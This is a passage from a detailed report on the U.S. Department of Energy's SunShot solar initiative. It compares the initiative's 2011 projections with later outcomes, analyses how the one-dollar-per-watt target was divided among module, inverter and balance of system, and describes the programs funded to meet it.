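Price mattered most. Eurek and colleagues found a threshold between $2.00 and $1.50 per watt, where a further cut in price brought a disproportionate increase in construction. By 2030, the model built 41% of the SunShot case's utility-scale capacity at $2.00 and 84% at $1.50. One dollar was not a tipping point in these results, although the last 50 cents mattered more in the long run, with the $1.50 case 30% behind the SunShot case by 2050.

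A low price did not guarantee high deployment either. Under all five unfavourable assumptions, solar capacity in 2050 was lower at one dollar per watt than at two dollars under the original assumptions. Removing the growth limits raised total solar capacity in 2030 by more than 60%, so the SunShot case was not the upper bound that Ramesh had described, even at SunShot prices.

### What gradual improvement could deliver

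The study also examined whether the industry could reach a dollar per watt without a new program. Before SunShot began, NREL had worked with solar companies on detailed models of the cost of each manufacturing and installation step. Analysts checked the models against current prices, then added the improvements they considered possible with existing technology. They allowed for cuts of up to 66% in inverter costs and up to 50% in installation materials and labour.

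On this evolutionary path, the U.S. Department of Energy projected that by 2020 utility-scale systems would cost $1.70 to $1.90 per watt, commercial systems about $2.00, and residential systems about $2.30. The typical silicon module would sell for $1.01 per watt and convert 21.5% of sunlight into electricity, up from about 15% in 2010. In a more optimistic version, the module cost 68 cents per watt, but the whole system still cost well over the target.

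Cadmium telluride modules were on course to become cheaper than silicon ones, but they were smaller and less efficient, so a plant needed more of them for the same output. The extra racks, wiring and labour offset part of the saving.

DOE concluded, as its staff had in 2010, that gradual improvement of silicon and cadmium telluride was unlikely to be enough. It suggested cells with several layers, each tuned to a different part of the sunlight, or thin films sealed in flexible plastic instead of glass, but did not claim to know which technology would succeed. With silicon modules at $1.01 per watt, the rest of the plant would cost roughly 70 to 90 cents per watt, so even a free module would barely have brought the total below a dollar.

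DOE measured SunShot's benefits against a reference case with a 2020 price of $2.51, although the evolutionary path, which also excluded the SunShot price cuts, led to $1.70–1.90. Eurek and colleagues modeled prices on either side of that path and found that $1.50 gave 176 GW of utility-scale solar by 2030 and $2.00 gave 85 GW, compared with 11 GW in the reference case. Much of the growth that DOE credited to meeting the SunShot targets could therefore have come from ordinary progress.

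Ordinary progress was faster than DOE expected. Before DOE published the study, the spot price of silicon modules had already fallen almost to the study's forecast for 2020. Spot prices can fall below what manufacturers can sustain, so this alone did not refute the forecast. But large plants that opened in 2024 cost an average of $1.22 per DC watt, even in 2024 dollars, and silicon and cadmium telluride were still the dominant technologies.

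### The projection and what happened

U.S. solar capacity has grown faster than in the SunShot case. The Department of Energy projected 11 GW in 2015, 53 GW in 2020 and 182 GW in 2025. The country actually had about 25 GW in 2015 and nearly 100 GW in 2020, and it passed 200 GW in 2024.

Solar's share of electricity is closer to the projection. Solar, including rooftops, supplied about 7% of U.S. generation in 2024 and between 8% and 9% in 2025, according to Energy Information Administration data. The SunShot case implies about 8% for 2025, at the output per gigawatt that DOE assumed. Solar would have to gain roughly another percentage point each year to reach 14% by 2030.

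Solar reached this level under conditions very different from those in the model. DOE assumed that natural gas prices would rise by about 50% by 2030 and 95% by 2050. Instead, the benchmark U.S. price, not adjusted for inflation, fell from about $4.40 per million British thermal units in 2010 to about $2.20 in 2024, then recovered to about $3.50 in 2025. In the scenario with the cheapest gas that Eurek and colleagues tested, utility-scale solar capacity was 27% lower in 2050. A smaller cut in the gas price forecast hardly affected solar, because the additional gas plants mostly replaced coal.

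Weak demand for electricity should also have held solar back. DOE expected demand to grow by about 1% a year, but it barely grew in the 2010s and only picked up again in the 2020s. In the sensitivity study, flat demand reduced solar deployment more than any other single change except a change in the price of solar itself.

Federal subsidies had the opposite effect. DOE correctly assumed that there would be no national carbon price, but it also assumed that the 30% investment tax credit for solar would end after 2016 without a replacement. Congress instead extended solar tax credits several times before voting in 2025 to phase them out early. Because developers had this help throughout, solar's growth can't show how well it would have done on price alone.

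The U.S. Department of Energy's SunShot Vision Study limited the growth of utility-scale photovoltaics too tightly. To avoid a boom that would leave factories idle afterwards, it capped annual construction at 15 GW (DC) and allowed it to at most double in each two-year step. In 2024, developers added about 30 GW (AC), or roughly 40 GW (DC).

DOE correctly expected investors to be wary of coal, but it underestimated how far coal would decline. Because future climate policy was uncertain, it added a 6% risk premium to the return investors would require from new coal plants. Even so, the SunShot case projected that coal plants would generate about 1,560 TWh in 2030, down from 1,849 TWh in 2010. They generated only about 650 TWh in 2024, and by then utilities had almost stopped building them. This undermines the study's estimate of emissions reductions in 2050, most of which were to come from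 solar replacing new coal plants.

DOE's largest miss was concentrating solar power, which it projected would reach 12 GW by 2025 and 28 GW by 2030. The country has less than 2 GW. In the model, these plants supplied much of the solar electricity after sunset, so the grid needed only 29 GW of other storage by 2030, including pumped hydro. By the end of 2024, batteries alone had reached about 26 GW.

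## How the dollar was divided among module, inverter and balance of system

The one-dollar target came from the price of wholesale electricity, so it did not specify what each component should cost. In the 2010 workshop paper, U.S. Department of Energy staff divided the dollar into three targets: 50 cents per watt for the module, 40 cents for balance of system (BOS) and installation, and 10 cents for power electronics. The table compares these targets with the paper's estimates for 2010 and its projection for 2016 without a new program.

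| Component | 2010 | 2016 projection | One-dollar target | Cut from 2010 | Cut from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module | $1.70 | $1.05 | $0.50 | 71% | 52% |
| BOS and installation | $1.48 | $0.97 | $0.40 | 73% | 59% |
| Power electronics | $0.22 | $0.18 | $0.10 | 55% | 44% |
| Total | $3.40 | $2.20 | $1.00 | 71% | 55% |

Balance-of-system (BOS) prices had to fall furthest, and the required cut grew as DOE revised its starting prices. In its January 2012 slides, DOE kept the 50/40/10 split but put the 2010 BOS price at $1.88 per watt. A month later, DOE's *Vision Study* put it at about $2.00, so reaching the 40-cent BOS target would require an 80% cut.

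DOE staff called the analysis behind the split preliminary and did not show it. The numbers in the paper's appendices suggest it was quite simple.

### The 48, 44 and 8 cents in the appendices

In the appendices, U.S. Department of Energy staff also used 48 cents for the module, 44 for BOS and 8 for power electronics. These add up to a dollar too. They are what remains if every part of the 2016 projection shrinks in the same proportion until the total falls from $2.20 to $1.00:

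- Module: $1.05 ÷ 2.20 = 47.7 cents
- BOS and installation: $0.97 ÷ 2.20 = 44.1 cents
- Power electronics: $0.18 ÷ 2.20 = 8.2 cents

The smaller items also fit this calculation, though DOE staff did not say they used it. For 2016 they projected 38 cents for BOS hardware, 41 cents for installation labour and overhead, and 18 cents for permits, design and management. Dividing these by 2.20 gives 17, 19 and 8 cents, the paper's figures for the one-dollar plant. DOE staff did write that they split the module's 48 cents among capital, materials and labour in the proportions projected for 2016.

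The published split may simply be 48, 44 and 8 cents rounded to the nearest ten cents, which gives 50, 40 and 10. Giving the module half the total would also have looked natural to people in the industry, since the module made up exactly half of DOE's 2010 price.

If the component targets were set by shrinking every part in proportion, they depend less on engineering analysis than they appear to. That method requires the same 55% cut from each part, whether engineers have been refining it for decades or have barely started. Rounding then gave power electronics about a fifth more than its proportional share and BOS about a tenth less, though nothing in the paper suggests that BOS costs were easier to cut. DOE staff did analyze the engineering, but they did so to work out what a module or an inverter would have to be like to meet its target.

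### Where the tables disagree

DOE staff wrote the paper to start a discussion, and they do not seem to have reconciled its parts. The appendix on ways to cut costs uses 50 cents for the module, 44 for balance of system and 8 for power electronics, which add up to $1.02. It cites the paper's main cost table for the 44 cents, but that table lists 40.

Some of the 2010 columns don't add up either. One breakdown of the silicon module lists 24 cents for capital, $1.11 for materials, 27 cents for labour and 79 cents for profit margin, which add up to $2.41, but it gives the total as $1.70. A later table with the same headings lists 20, 79, 9 and 62 cents, which do add up to $1.70. Lushetsky showed the faulty column on a slide at the workshop. It puts the required cut in materials cost at 79%, rather than the 71% that the consistent figures give.

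The 2010 items for balance of system (BOS) add up to $1.29, not $1.48. The 19-cent difference equals the item for installer overhead, so someone may have counted overhead twice. Another table, mentioned earlier, lists BOS at $2.20.

The labour figures differ by a factor of about three. The balance-of-system breakdown puts installation labour at 38 cents per watt. Elsewhere, U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) staff put it at 10 to 15 cents for a 20-megawatt plant that took 100 people six months to install. Wages could explain the gap. A hundred people working full time for six months put in about 104,000 hours. That labour would cost 38 cents per watt at $72.85 an hour, the national average that DOE staff quoted for the full cost of an electrician. The lower estimate of 10 to 15 cents implies a rate of only $19 to $29 an hour.

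These slips don't change the 50/40/10 split, since it still adds up to a dollar. But they make it hard to tell how far the price of each part had to fall, especially for BOS, whose 2010 price is given as anywhere from $1.29 to $2.20 depending on the page.

### How module efficiency changes every price

A factory makes modules by the square metre, and a construction crew fills a field with them by the square metre, but DOE set its targets per watt. One formula connects the two:

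**price per watt = price per square metre ÷ watts per square metre**

At 25% efficiency, a square metre of module is rated at 250 watts, so a price of 50 cents per watt equals $125 per square metre (0.50 × 250). The U.S. Department of Energy used this figure as its cost target when it listed the technical obstacles for each type of solar cell.

The same division applies to the racks. Racking hardware for 14.4%-efficient silicon modules, which produce 144 watts per square metre, cost 25 cents per watt in 2010, or $36 per square metre. Under a 25%-efficient module, the same rack costs 14 cents per watt because each square metre carries 250 watts.

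| Module efficiency | Watts per square metre | Module price per square metre at 50 cents per watt | Cost of the same $36 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | $50 | 36 cents per watt |
| 14.4% | 144 | $72 | 25 cents per watt |
| 20% | 200 | $100 | 18 cents per watt |
| 25% | 250 | $125 | 14 cents per watt |
| 29% | 290 | $145 | 12 cents per watt |

DOE staff put so much weight on efficiency because a more efficient module could meet the target of 50 cents per watt at a higher price per square metre. A 2010 silicon module sold for about $245 per square metre. If its efficiency had stayed at 14.4%, that price would have had to fall 71%, to $72. At 25% efficiency, it would have had to fall by only about half. More efficient modules also need less land, wiring, shipping and labour for the same output.

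If modules reached 25% efficiency, and the module and the entire BOS still cost the same per square metre as in 2010, the price of the whole plant would drop from $3.40 to about $2.05 per watt, more than half of the way to a dollar. The actual saving would be smaller because part of the BOS cost depends little on area. A grid connection, for example, costs about the same whatever module is used.

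Lushetsky allowed for this in a more detailed estimate of all costs outside the module, including maintenance. They came to about $1.42 per watt with the 14.4% module and $1.13 with a 25% module, the best practical for silicon, a saving of 20%. Even the lower figure exceeded the dollar target for the whole system, and the goal for these costs was 50 cents. He estimated that closing the remaining gap would require cutting inverter and maintenance costs by two-thirds, wiring and installation by half, and racking and related hardware by a third.

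The link also means that a component can miss its target and still make the plant cheaper. Suppose racks, land and labour cost $60 per square metre. A 15% efficient module priced at 50 cents per watt meets DOE's target, but racks, land and labour add 40 cents per watt, for a total of 90 cents. A 25% efficient module priced at 60 cents misses the target by 10 cents, but the other costs add only 24 cents, for a total of 84. A module program judged only by the 50-cent target would choose the 15% module, even though the plant would cost more.

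The U.S. Department of Energy made the same point in the *Vision Study*, noting that efficient modules might cost more per watt yet lower the cost of the rest of the system, so several combinations could reach the overall target. The workshop paper had also warned that a program for each part would succeed only if its managers understood the problems of the other parts. The three targets still add up to a dollar per watt, but they are only one of many ways to reach it, and module design largely determines how hard the BOS target is to meet.

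### What 50 cents demanded of the module

U.S. Department of Energy staff translated the 50 cents into requirements for the module. It had to convert more than 25% of sunlight into electricity and last at least 30 years, long enough to repay the cost of installing and disposing of it. Its materials had to be abundant and either non-toxic or covered by a recycling plan, and its backing had to be cheaper and lighter than glass.

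They also broke down the price itself:

| Part of the module price | 2010 | One-dollar plant |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and equipment | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| Materials | $0.79 | $0.23 |
| Labour | $0.09 | $0.06 |
| Profit margin | $0.62 | $0.11 |
| Total | $1.70 | $0.50 |

More than 40% of the saving was to come out of profit margins. A silicon module passed through up to four companies, from purifying the silicon to final assembly, and each added a margin. First Solar, by contrast, turned glass and other basic materials into finished thin-film modules in a single factory. DOE staff wanted the industry to move in that direction, partly because it would weaken the advantage of Chinese silicon manufacturers.

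The 10 cents for the factory allowed an investment of about 70 cents per watt of yearly capacity. A factory that makes 100 megawatts of modules a year could therefore cost about $70 million. Over seven years, the period DOE used for depreciation, it would make 700 megawatts of modules, so the investment would come to 10 cents per watt. Labour had to stay below 6 cents per watt, which Lushetsky equated to 120 workers at the same factory, each paid $50,000 a year.

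Staff at the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) thought 70 cents was about half of what the best thin-film factories cost. The *Vision Study* gives $1 to $2 for new factories, but the same chapter cites a figure of 64 cents from First Solar's 2009 annual report. Perhaps that figure leaves out some costs. If not, First Solar had already met the 70-cent requirement before DOE wrote it down.

Materials were the tightest constraint. DOE staff converted 23 cents per watt into $68 per square metre by assuming an efficiency of 29%, the theoretical limit for an ordinary silicon cell, which no factory could expect to reach. Lushetsky's slide has the same $68 but gives the efficiency as 25%, which would allow only $58. Glass, the back sheet and the plastic that seals the cells already cost about $18 per square metre, nearly a third of the $58, before the manufacturer bought any silicon, silver or aluminium.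 The frame and other structural parts could take up another quarter of the budget.

This is the reasoning behind the price floors mentioned earlier, 73 cents per watt for silicon modules and 63 for cadmium telluride. Both proved far too high. The silicon figure assumed 24% efficient cells, purified silicon at $32 per kilogram and very thin wafers made without sawing waste. In Lushetsky's cost model, such cells yield modules that are 21.5% efficient. At 73 cents per watt, these modules cost $157 per square metre, but they would have to cost $108 to meet the target.

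Cadmium telluride had the opposite problem. In 2010, a module with an efficiency of 10.8% sold for 98 cents per watt, or $106 per square metre. That was already below the $125 that DOE allowed, but each square metre delivered only 108 watts. The 63-cent floor assumed an efficiency of 14%, which put the price at about $88 per square metre. To sell for 50 cents per watt at $88 per square metre, the module would have needed an efficiency of 17.6%, higher than the roughly 17% that the best laboratory cells had reached.

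U.S. Department of Energy staff thought that larger crystal grains would probably improve cadmium telluride cells, but that growing them by depositing the material more slowly would slow production and make each module more expensive. First Solar's efficiency had barely risen above 11% in recent years.

Cadmium telluride cost less per square metre than silicon but was less efficient. DOE staff hoped for a technology that was both cheap and efficient, most likely a thin film that a factory could print onto a long roll of metal or plastic. One candidate was CIGS, a compound of copper, indium, gallium and selenium. Factory-made CIGS modules converted only 10% to 11% of sunlight to electricity, but laboratory cells had passed 20%, so there was a lot of room for improvement. But indium and gallium are scarce, so DOE staff also pointed to CZTS, a related material that uses zinc and tin instead.

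The requirements sometimes conflicted. Removing the glass would save money and weight, but glass keeps out water vapour, which ruins thin films. A plastic cover would have to block moisture for 30 years and survive hail. DOE staff listed such obstacles for eight technologies, sorted by whether they hindered the efficiency, the price or the 30-year life. Their grading scheme, borrowed from Sematech, a consortium of computer chip manufacturers, runs from problems with a solution ready for the factory to problems with no known solution.

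Manufacturers of silicon modules were more hopeful about their own technology. Swanson (2012), in *The SunShot Swerve*, called a silicon module at 60 cents per watt "conceivable", 13 cents below DOE's floor. Dick Swanson had an interest in the answer as president emeritus of SunPower, which sold some of the most efficient modules on the market, but he also had production data. In a recent run, half of SunPower's cells had exceeded 23.6% efficiency, and NREL had measured one of its modules at 21.2%. DOE's most favourable assumptions for silicon in 2030 were 24% for the average cell and 21.5% for the module, so SunPower had nearly reached those figures 18 years early. But its modules were still expensive to make, and even 60 cents would have missed the target.

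### What 10 cents demanded of the power electronics

The inverter was the smallest item in the budget, at 22 cents per watt in 2010, and its target required the smallest reduction. U.S. Department of Energy staff were more worried about how often it broke than about its price. Inverters lasted 10 to 15 years in plants meant to run for 30. They were the most common point of failure, accounted for a large part of maintenance costs, and wasted about 4% of the electricity.

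The installed price per watt doesn't include the cost of replacing equipment later. An inverter that costs 10 cents per watt and lasts 15 years meets the target, but a plant that runs for 30 years needs two, for a total of 20 cents per watt before discounting and labour. A 15-cent inverter that lasts 30 years costs less overall, even though it misses the target. DOE staff therefore asked for a 30-year life and an efficiency above 95% in addition to the price.

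The breakdown of electricity costs also includes a target for upkeep, which the one-dollar split leaves out. Upkeep had to fall from 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour to 0.3, a 77% cut, larger than for any of the three components. Much of this reduction depended on inverters that did not need repair.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Vision Study* later relaxed the assumed inverter lifetime to 20 years, so the owner of a SunShot plant would still have to buy a replacement, at 10 cents per watt. It also assumed that inverter efficiency would rise from 96% to 98% and that losses before the inverter, from dirt, wiring and mismatched modules, would fall from 9.5% to 6.5%. Together, these changes would yield about 5% more electricity from the same modules. The price per watt doesn't reflect this gain, because it is based on the modules' rated DC output.

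The weak part of the inverter was the electrolytic capacitor, which stores charge to smooth the current. U.S. Department of Energy staff gave its failure rate as 0.2% per 1,000 hours, eight times that of a ceramic capacitor. If those rates stayed constant and the inverter ran day and night, about 41% of electrolytic capacitors would fail within 30 years, compared with 6% of ceramic ones. An inverter contains many capacitors, so it was unlikely to last as long as the modules. But electrolytic capacitors hold more energy for their size, and designers could not replace them with another type without changing the circuit.

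DOE staff saw two ways to redesign the equipment. One was to make the large central inverter switch much faster. A megawatt-scale inverter weighed over 10,000 pounds and took up more than 500 cubic feet, largely because its transformer ran at the grid's frequency of 60 cycles per second. A transformer passes energy in portions, one per cycle, so at a higher frequency each portion is smaller and the iron core can be smaller too.

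Ordinary silicon switches could not combine high speed with high voltage. Silicon carbide, a semiconductor that withstands higher voltages, was expected to switch 13,000 volts up to 50,000 times per second, more than 800 times the grid frequency. DOE staff estimated that the transformer's core could then shrink from 8,000 pounds to less than 100. The core would also need new magnetic materials, because ordinary ones lose too much energy as heat at that speed.

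The alternative was a small inverter on every module. Factories could mass-produce these like other consumer electronics, and a shaded or broken module would no longer reduce the output of its neighbours. But the electronics would have to survive temperatures of about 100°C on the back of the module. Each module would deliver AC directly, which would simplify the wiring and reduce the need for electricians. Most of that saving would be in balance-of-system costs, so a small inverter could cost more than its 10-cent target and still pay for itself.

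### What 40 cents demanded of the balance of system

Balance of system has no dominant part that a better design could replace. U.S. Department of Energy staff wanted to cut installation labour to about 5 cents per watt and racking hardware to about 20 cents. The 40-cent balance-of-system target would then leave about 15 cents for wiring, permits, design, overhead and everything else, which together cost 66 cents in 2010.

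The 20 cents for racks is more than the 17 cents that the paper's own BOS table allows for racks, wiring and other hardware combined. It is also more than the 14 cents that an unchanged 2010 rack would cost with 25%-efficient modules. Either DOE staff did not apply their own efficiency requirement here, or they expected racks to become more expensive per square metre.

Labour was the bolder target. The crew of 100 that took six months to build a 20-megawatt plant covered about 150 acres. DOE staff compared this with a combine harvester, which can harvest 200 acres a day, and imagined a machine that would install posts, racks, modules and wiring in one pass. Post-driving machines already existed. Flexible modules might allow a simpler method, in which a tractor could roll them out across a field as farmers do with plastic sheeting over strawberries.

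The labour target of 5 cents per watt required a much larger cut if the higher figure for labour costs is right. Five cents would pay for two to three months of the crew's work if six months cost 10 to 15 cents per watt, but only about three and a half weeks if six months cost 38 cents.

The comparison with a harvester is also a little misleading, because DOE estimated that only a fifth of the labour at a large plant was mechanical work and most of the rest was electrical connections. A machine that set every post and module but left the wiring to electricians would save at most about 8 of the 38 cents. Snap-together connectors and modules with built-in electronics would probably have saved more, which may be why DOE staff also required parts that workers without special training could assemble.

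In June 2010, the Rocky Mountain Institute (RMI) brought more than 50 installers, manufacturers, engineers and other specialists to San Jose for a three-day design workshop on balance of system (BOS) costs. *Achieving Low-Cost Solar PV* (Bony, Doig et al., 2010) reported that BOS costs of 60 to 90 cents per watt could be achieved in less than five years, about half the BOS costs of the best projects at the time.

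RMI counted the inverter as part of BOS, so its range of 60 to 90 cents per watt should be compared with DOE's combined target of 50 cents, which was 40 for BOS and 10 for power electronics. RMI's starting estimate for ground-mounted plants was $1.60 per watt, close to DOE's $1.70. The participants had also aimed for 50 cents but fell 10 to 40 cents short. Bony and colleagues thought that reaching 50 cents or less would take a new approach, such as solar cells that work with a radically different mounting structure. Adding a 50-cent module to RMI's range gives a total of $1.10 to $1.40 per watt for the plant.

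The participants found many small savings, the largest of which involved wind. Structural engineers at the workshop estimated that wind accounted for up to three-quarters of the cost of the supporting structure. Fences, staggered rows and gaps between modules could reduce the force of the wind by 30% to 35%, and the outer rows of a large plant can cut the wind load on the middle to a third. But the American structural standard, written for buildings, often made no allowance for such shielding. Builders therefore paid for steel they may not have needed, and would continue to do so unless the standard changed.

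In their slides *Achieving Low-Cost Solar PV*, Bony and Newman (2010) estimated balance-of-system (BOS) costs of 88 cents per watt for one complete ground-mounted design. The cost of the supporting structure, including installation, fell from about 70 cents to 31, and business costs such as contracts and permits fell by 44%. The design also moved some of the inverter's electronics into the modules, which let the manufacturer leave out other parts and saved 20 cents per watt on the module. Subtracting that saving from the BOS costs brought them down to 68 cents. Under DOE's split, the saving would count towards the module target, even though it came from redesigning the electrical system.

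RMI's estimate is evidence against a claim by U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) staff that no meaningful cut in BOS costs was possible without more efficient modules. The RMI participants assumed conventional rigid modules and still estimated that these costs could be cut roughly in half, before any gains from higher efficiency. If their modules were about as efficient as DOE's 14.4% ones, raising the efficiency to 25% would lower the cost of the structure from 31 cents to about 18. RMI's figures were rough estimates for designs that nobody had built, so they show only that experienced people thought the savings plausible. The industry models behind DOE's evolutionary path implied a similar cost, about 70 to 90 cents for everything except the module.

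RMI and DOE differed on how much the 50 cents would add to the price of electricity. Bony and colleagues equated it with about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, including maintenance. In DOE's workshop paper, the same items add up to 2.1 cents. RMI must have assumed less sunshine or higher financing or maintenance costs. Under its assumptions, BOS alone would have accounted for most of the 5.72 cents that wholesale electricity cost.

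### Soft costs within the 40 cents

The split for large plants has no separate target for soft costs. The U.S. Department of Energy listed hard and soft BOS items separately in the *Vision Study*, with ways to reduce each, but set only a combined figure. It did the same for rooftop systems:

| Target, cents per watt | Utility-scale | Commercial | Residential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module | 50 | 52 | 54 |
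| Power electronics | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| BOS, hard and soft | 40 | 62 | 84 |
| Total | 100 | 125 | 150 |

The target for a home system is 50 cents per watt higher than the target for a large plant, and balance of system accounts for 44 cents of the difference. The module and inverter targets hardly differ because these products are much the same everywhere.

The workshop paper allows an estimate of soft costs at a large plant. In its 44-cent version of the balance of system, U.S. Department of Energy staff allotted 19 cents to installation labour and overhead and 8 cents to permits, design and management. These soft costs total 27 cents, or about 61% of the balance of system. The same share of the published 40 cents is about 25 cents, half as much as the module. This estimate is rough because the overhead item includes some unspecified costs.

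Because balance of system had a single target, a program could meet it with cheaper steel while permits and overhead cost as much as before. This mattered little for a large plant, where permits cost only about 1 cent per watt in 2010. It mattered more for home systems, and a later U.S. Department of Energy chart for those systems gave soft costs a separate figure.

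## How the component targets were tied to teams and funding programs

Dividing the dollar into components gave DOE a way to organize its staff. The management chart in the U.S. Department of Energy's January 2012 slides shows three technical groups, one for modules and concentrating solar power, one for power electronics and the grid, and one for BOS. The chart lists no prices, but the groups match the component targets of 50, 10 and 40 cents per watt, respectively. A management team of ten, including Ramesh, ran the initiative. Kelly and the heads of ARPA-E and the Office of Science sat on its advisory board.

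The U.S. Department of Energy's *FY 2012 Congressional Budget Request* (2011), sent to Congress in the month of the launch, covers the year starting in October 2011. It repeats the 50/10/40 split but divides the photovoltaic money among three subprograms that don't match it. Photovoltaic research had the 50-cent module target. Systems Integration covered both power electronics and BOS hardware. Market Transformation covered permits, training and other non-hardware costs, and its stated goal was the full $1 per watt. Some work on racks and solar roofing came under photovoltaic research, so all three subprograms shared the 40 cents for BOS, and none had it as a target.

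By 2014 SunShot had five teams: photovoltaics, concentrating solar power, systems integration, technology to market, and soft costs. The photovoltaics team still had the 50-cent target, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, but it now aimed for 20% module efficiency, down from 25% in the workshop paper. The systems integration team was responsible for both power electronics and BOS hardware.

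### Management models and faster awards

In the 2010 workshop paper, U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) staff considered four ways to run the program. The first was modeled on Sematech, a consortium that chip manufacturers and the Pentagon's research agency funded together when the United States feared losing the chip industry to Japan. Sematech had a clean room running within 32 weeks. It worked because its members competed on chip design and could share what they learned about manufacturing equipment. Solar manufacturers, however, told DOE that they competed on materials and manufacturing.

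The second model was Lockheed's Skunk Works, a small team that built a prototype jet fighter in 143 days. It depended on an exclusive relationship with one company and on exceptional leadership. The third was DOE's own research hubs, which bring scientists and companies together on one problem. DOE could set up hubs quickly, but they did not work towards a fixed price by a fixed date. The last was the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves, which kept creative scientists focused on a practical device. But Groves did not have to sell a product, he could avoid most federal hiring and purchasing rules, and the government paid the entire bill.

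SunShot did not copy any of these. The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) kept its usual method of announcing a call for applications and having experts choose among them, but ran it much faster. DOE compared five calls from 2008 to 2010 with the first five SunShot calls. The table gives the average number of weeks for each stage.

| Stage | Before SunShot | SunShot, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving applications | 10.8 | 8.8 |
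| Reviewing them | 14.8 | 4.2 |
| Selecting winners | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| Announcing the awards | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Completing the process | 20.2 | 9.6 |
| Total | 56.4 | 28.0 |

Applicants had almost as long to write their proposals as before, so DOE's side of the process accounted for nearly all of the time saved. In one call, 202 teams sent letters of intent, 99 submitted full applications and 18 won. Three experts read each application, and teams asking for large sums had to take an oral exam. DOE did this while the number of federal staff, contractors and fellows fell from 63 to 49 during 2011. Part of the improvement may have come from a lighter workload, since DOE was also handing out economic stimulus money when it ran most of the older calls.

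### The residential breakdown

DOE's clearest link between targets and programs is a chart called "SunShot Funding Philosophy". It starts with a 2010 system price of $5.71 per watt, subtracts a planned saving for each component, and ends at $1.50. Under each saving, it lists the programs meant to deliver it. Some versions don't specify the type of system, but *Energizing American Competitiveness in Solar Technologies* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2012), a set of slides from a SunShot conference, labels the chart as residential, as does a later copy (U.S. Department of Energy, 2015).

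| Part of a home system | 2010 price per watt | Target | Planned cut | Cut in percent | Share of total cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module | $2.15 | $0.54 | $1.61 | 75% | 38% |
| Power electronics | $0.42 | $0.12 | $0.30 | 71% | 7% |
| BOS hardware | $0.46 | $0.19 | $0.27 | 59% | 6% |
| Soft costs | $2.69 | $0.65 | $2.04 | 76% | 48% |
| Total | $5.71 | $1.50 | $4.21 | 74% | 100% |

The figures are consistent, apart from a cent or so of rounding. The two BOS targets add up to the 84 cents that the *Vision Study* allowed for home systems. The chart also shows how those 84 cents were split, which finally gave soft costs a separate target.

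The starting price is less certain, since DOE's other figures for a home system in 2010 were $6 and about $6.50.

DOE did not explain how it arrived at 65 cents for soft costs. If every part of the $5.71 had shrunk in the same proportion, the targets would have been 56 cents for the module, 11 for power electronics and 83 for BOS. The actual targets are 54, 12 and 84. The residential division, like the utility one, is very close to a uniform cut, although DOE could also have reached it by adding a small markup to the utility targets for the module and inverter. DOE departed much from proportion only within BOS, where a uniform cut would have left 71 cents for soft costs and 12 for hardware. It sought a deeper cut in soft costs and a shallower one in racks and wiring.

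The chart divides the module's $1.61 saving into $1.02 from cheaper manufacturing and 59 cents from higher efficiency. It credits none of the efficiency gain to BOS, even though a more efficient module also needs fewer racks and less labour. By the chart's accounting, the BOS programs had to achieve their full $2.31 saving by other means.

Germany's solar prices were good evidence that soft costs could fall. In 2012, the U.S. Department of Energy put the price of a home system in Germany at about $2.50 per watt, less than Americans had paid in 2010 for soft costs alone. A German homeowner registered the system online with a one-page form that took about 15 minutes, and needed no permit if the house met the building code. German and American installers used much the same modules and inverters, so most of the price difference had to come from how companies and governments operated.

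### Programs for better cells and cheaper factories

The Foundational Program to Advance Cell Efficiency (F-PACE) aimed to bring the efficiency of factory-made cells closer to that of the best laboratory cells. The gap was widest in thin films such as cadmium telluride and CIGS. The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) and the National Science Foundation offered $39 million for this work (*DOE Announces Nearly $170 Million in Available Funding to Advance Solar Energy*, 2011).

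In its budget request, the U.S. Department of Energy had told Congress that it would move money from silicon to thin films to reach the 50-cent target. The awards only partly followed that plan. Based on the project descriptions in the department's *Advanced Solar Technology Award Selections for the SunShot Initiative* (2011), about half of F-PACE's $35.8 million went to two thin films, CIGS and cadmium telluride, about a third to silicon, and the rest to cells for concentrated sunlight. The largest grant, $6.2 million, went to NREL for CIGS. SolarWorld, a silicon manufacturer in Oregon, received $4.6 million to use lasers to make thinner, more efficient cells.

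Next Generation Photovoltaics funded earlier research, with 23 projects sharing $22.2 million. The University of California, Irvine, received $1.4 million to make a 10%-efficient cell from iron pyrite, or fool's gold, which is cheap and abundant. Bandgap Engineering received $750,000 to pursue a 36%-efficient cell using only silicon. Converting these efficiency targets into cents per watt requires a guess at what a factory for such cells would cost.

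Next-generation technologies were also unlikely to help by 2020. In its September 2011 press release, *DOE SunShot Initiative Accelerates Development of Cost-Competitive Solar Technologies*, the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) described them as 7 to 10 years from commercial readiness. That meant 2018 to 2021, which left little or no time to build factories before the deadline. DOE had told Congress that this research could make solar cheaper than $1 per watt, and that possibility justifies the research better than the 2020 target does.

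The factory programs came closer to using the 50-cent module target directly. SUNPATH, short for Scaling Up Nascent PV at Home, helped companies move from a pilot line to a first commercial factory. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, a winner had to demonstrate a cost per watt 15% below the industry leader's and make significant progress towards a module costing 50 cents per watt. The module also had to last more than 25 years and be efficient enough to keep BOS costs low. The efficiency condition ruled out modules that were cheap enough to meet the 50-cent target but too inefficient to keep BOS costs low.

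The 15% condition depended on the leader's costs, so a company could meet it while its module still cost far more than 50 cents per watt. A company could also miss it despite large improvements if the leader improved just as quickly. DOE spent $34.6 million on three SUNPATH awards and expected companies to contribute three dollars for each federal dollar.

The PV Manufacturing Initiative was the largest program by far, with $114.8 million for three awards. It paid groups of companies and universities to solve shared manufacturing problems. Sematech led one group, so DOE was trying the model despite the manufacturers' doubts about sharing. Another group was based at Stanford and Berkeley. Its principal investigator, Yi Cui, said in Greentech Media's *Stanford, Funded by DOE, Shooting for $0.50-per-Watt PV Modules* that its goal was 50 cents per watt, for which "everything needs to be very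 cheap", so the group could not focus on a single part of the module. In this case the component target did influence what the researchers chose to work on.

### Programs for inverters, racks and permits

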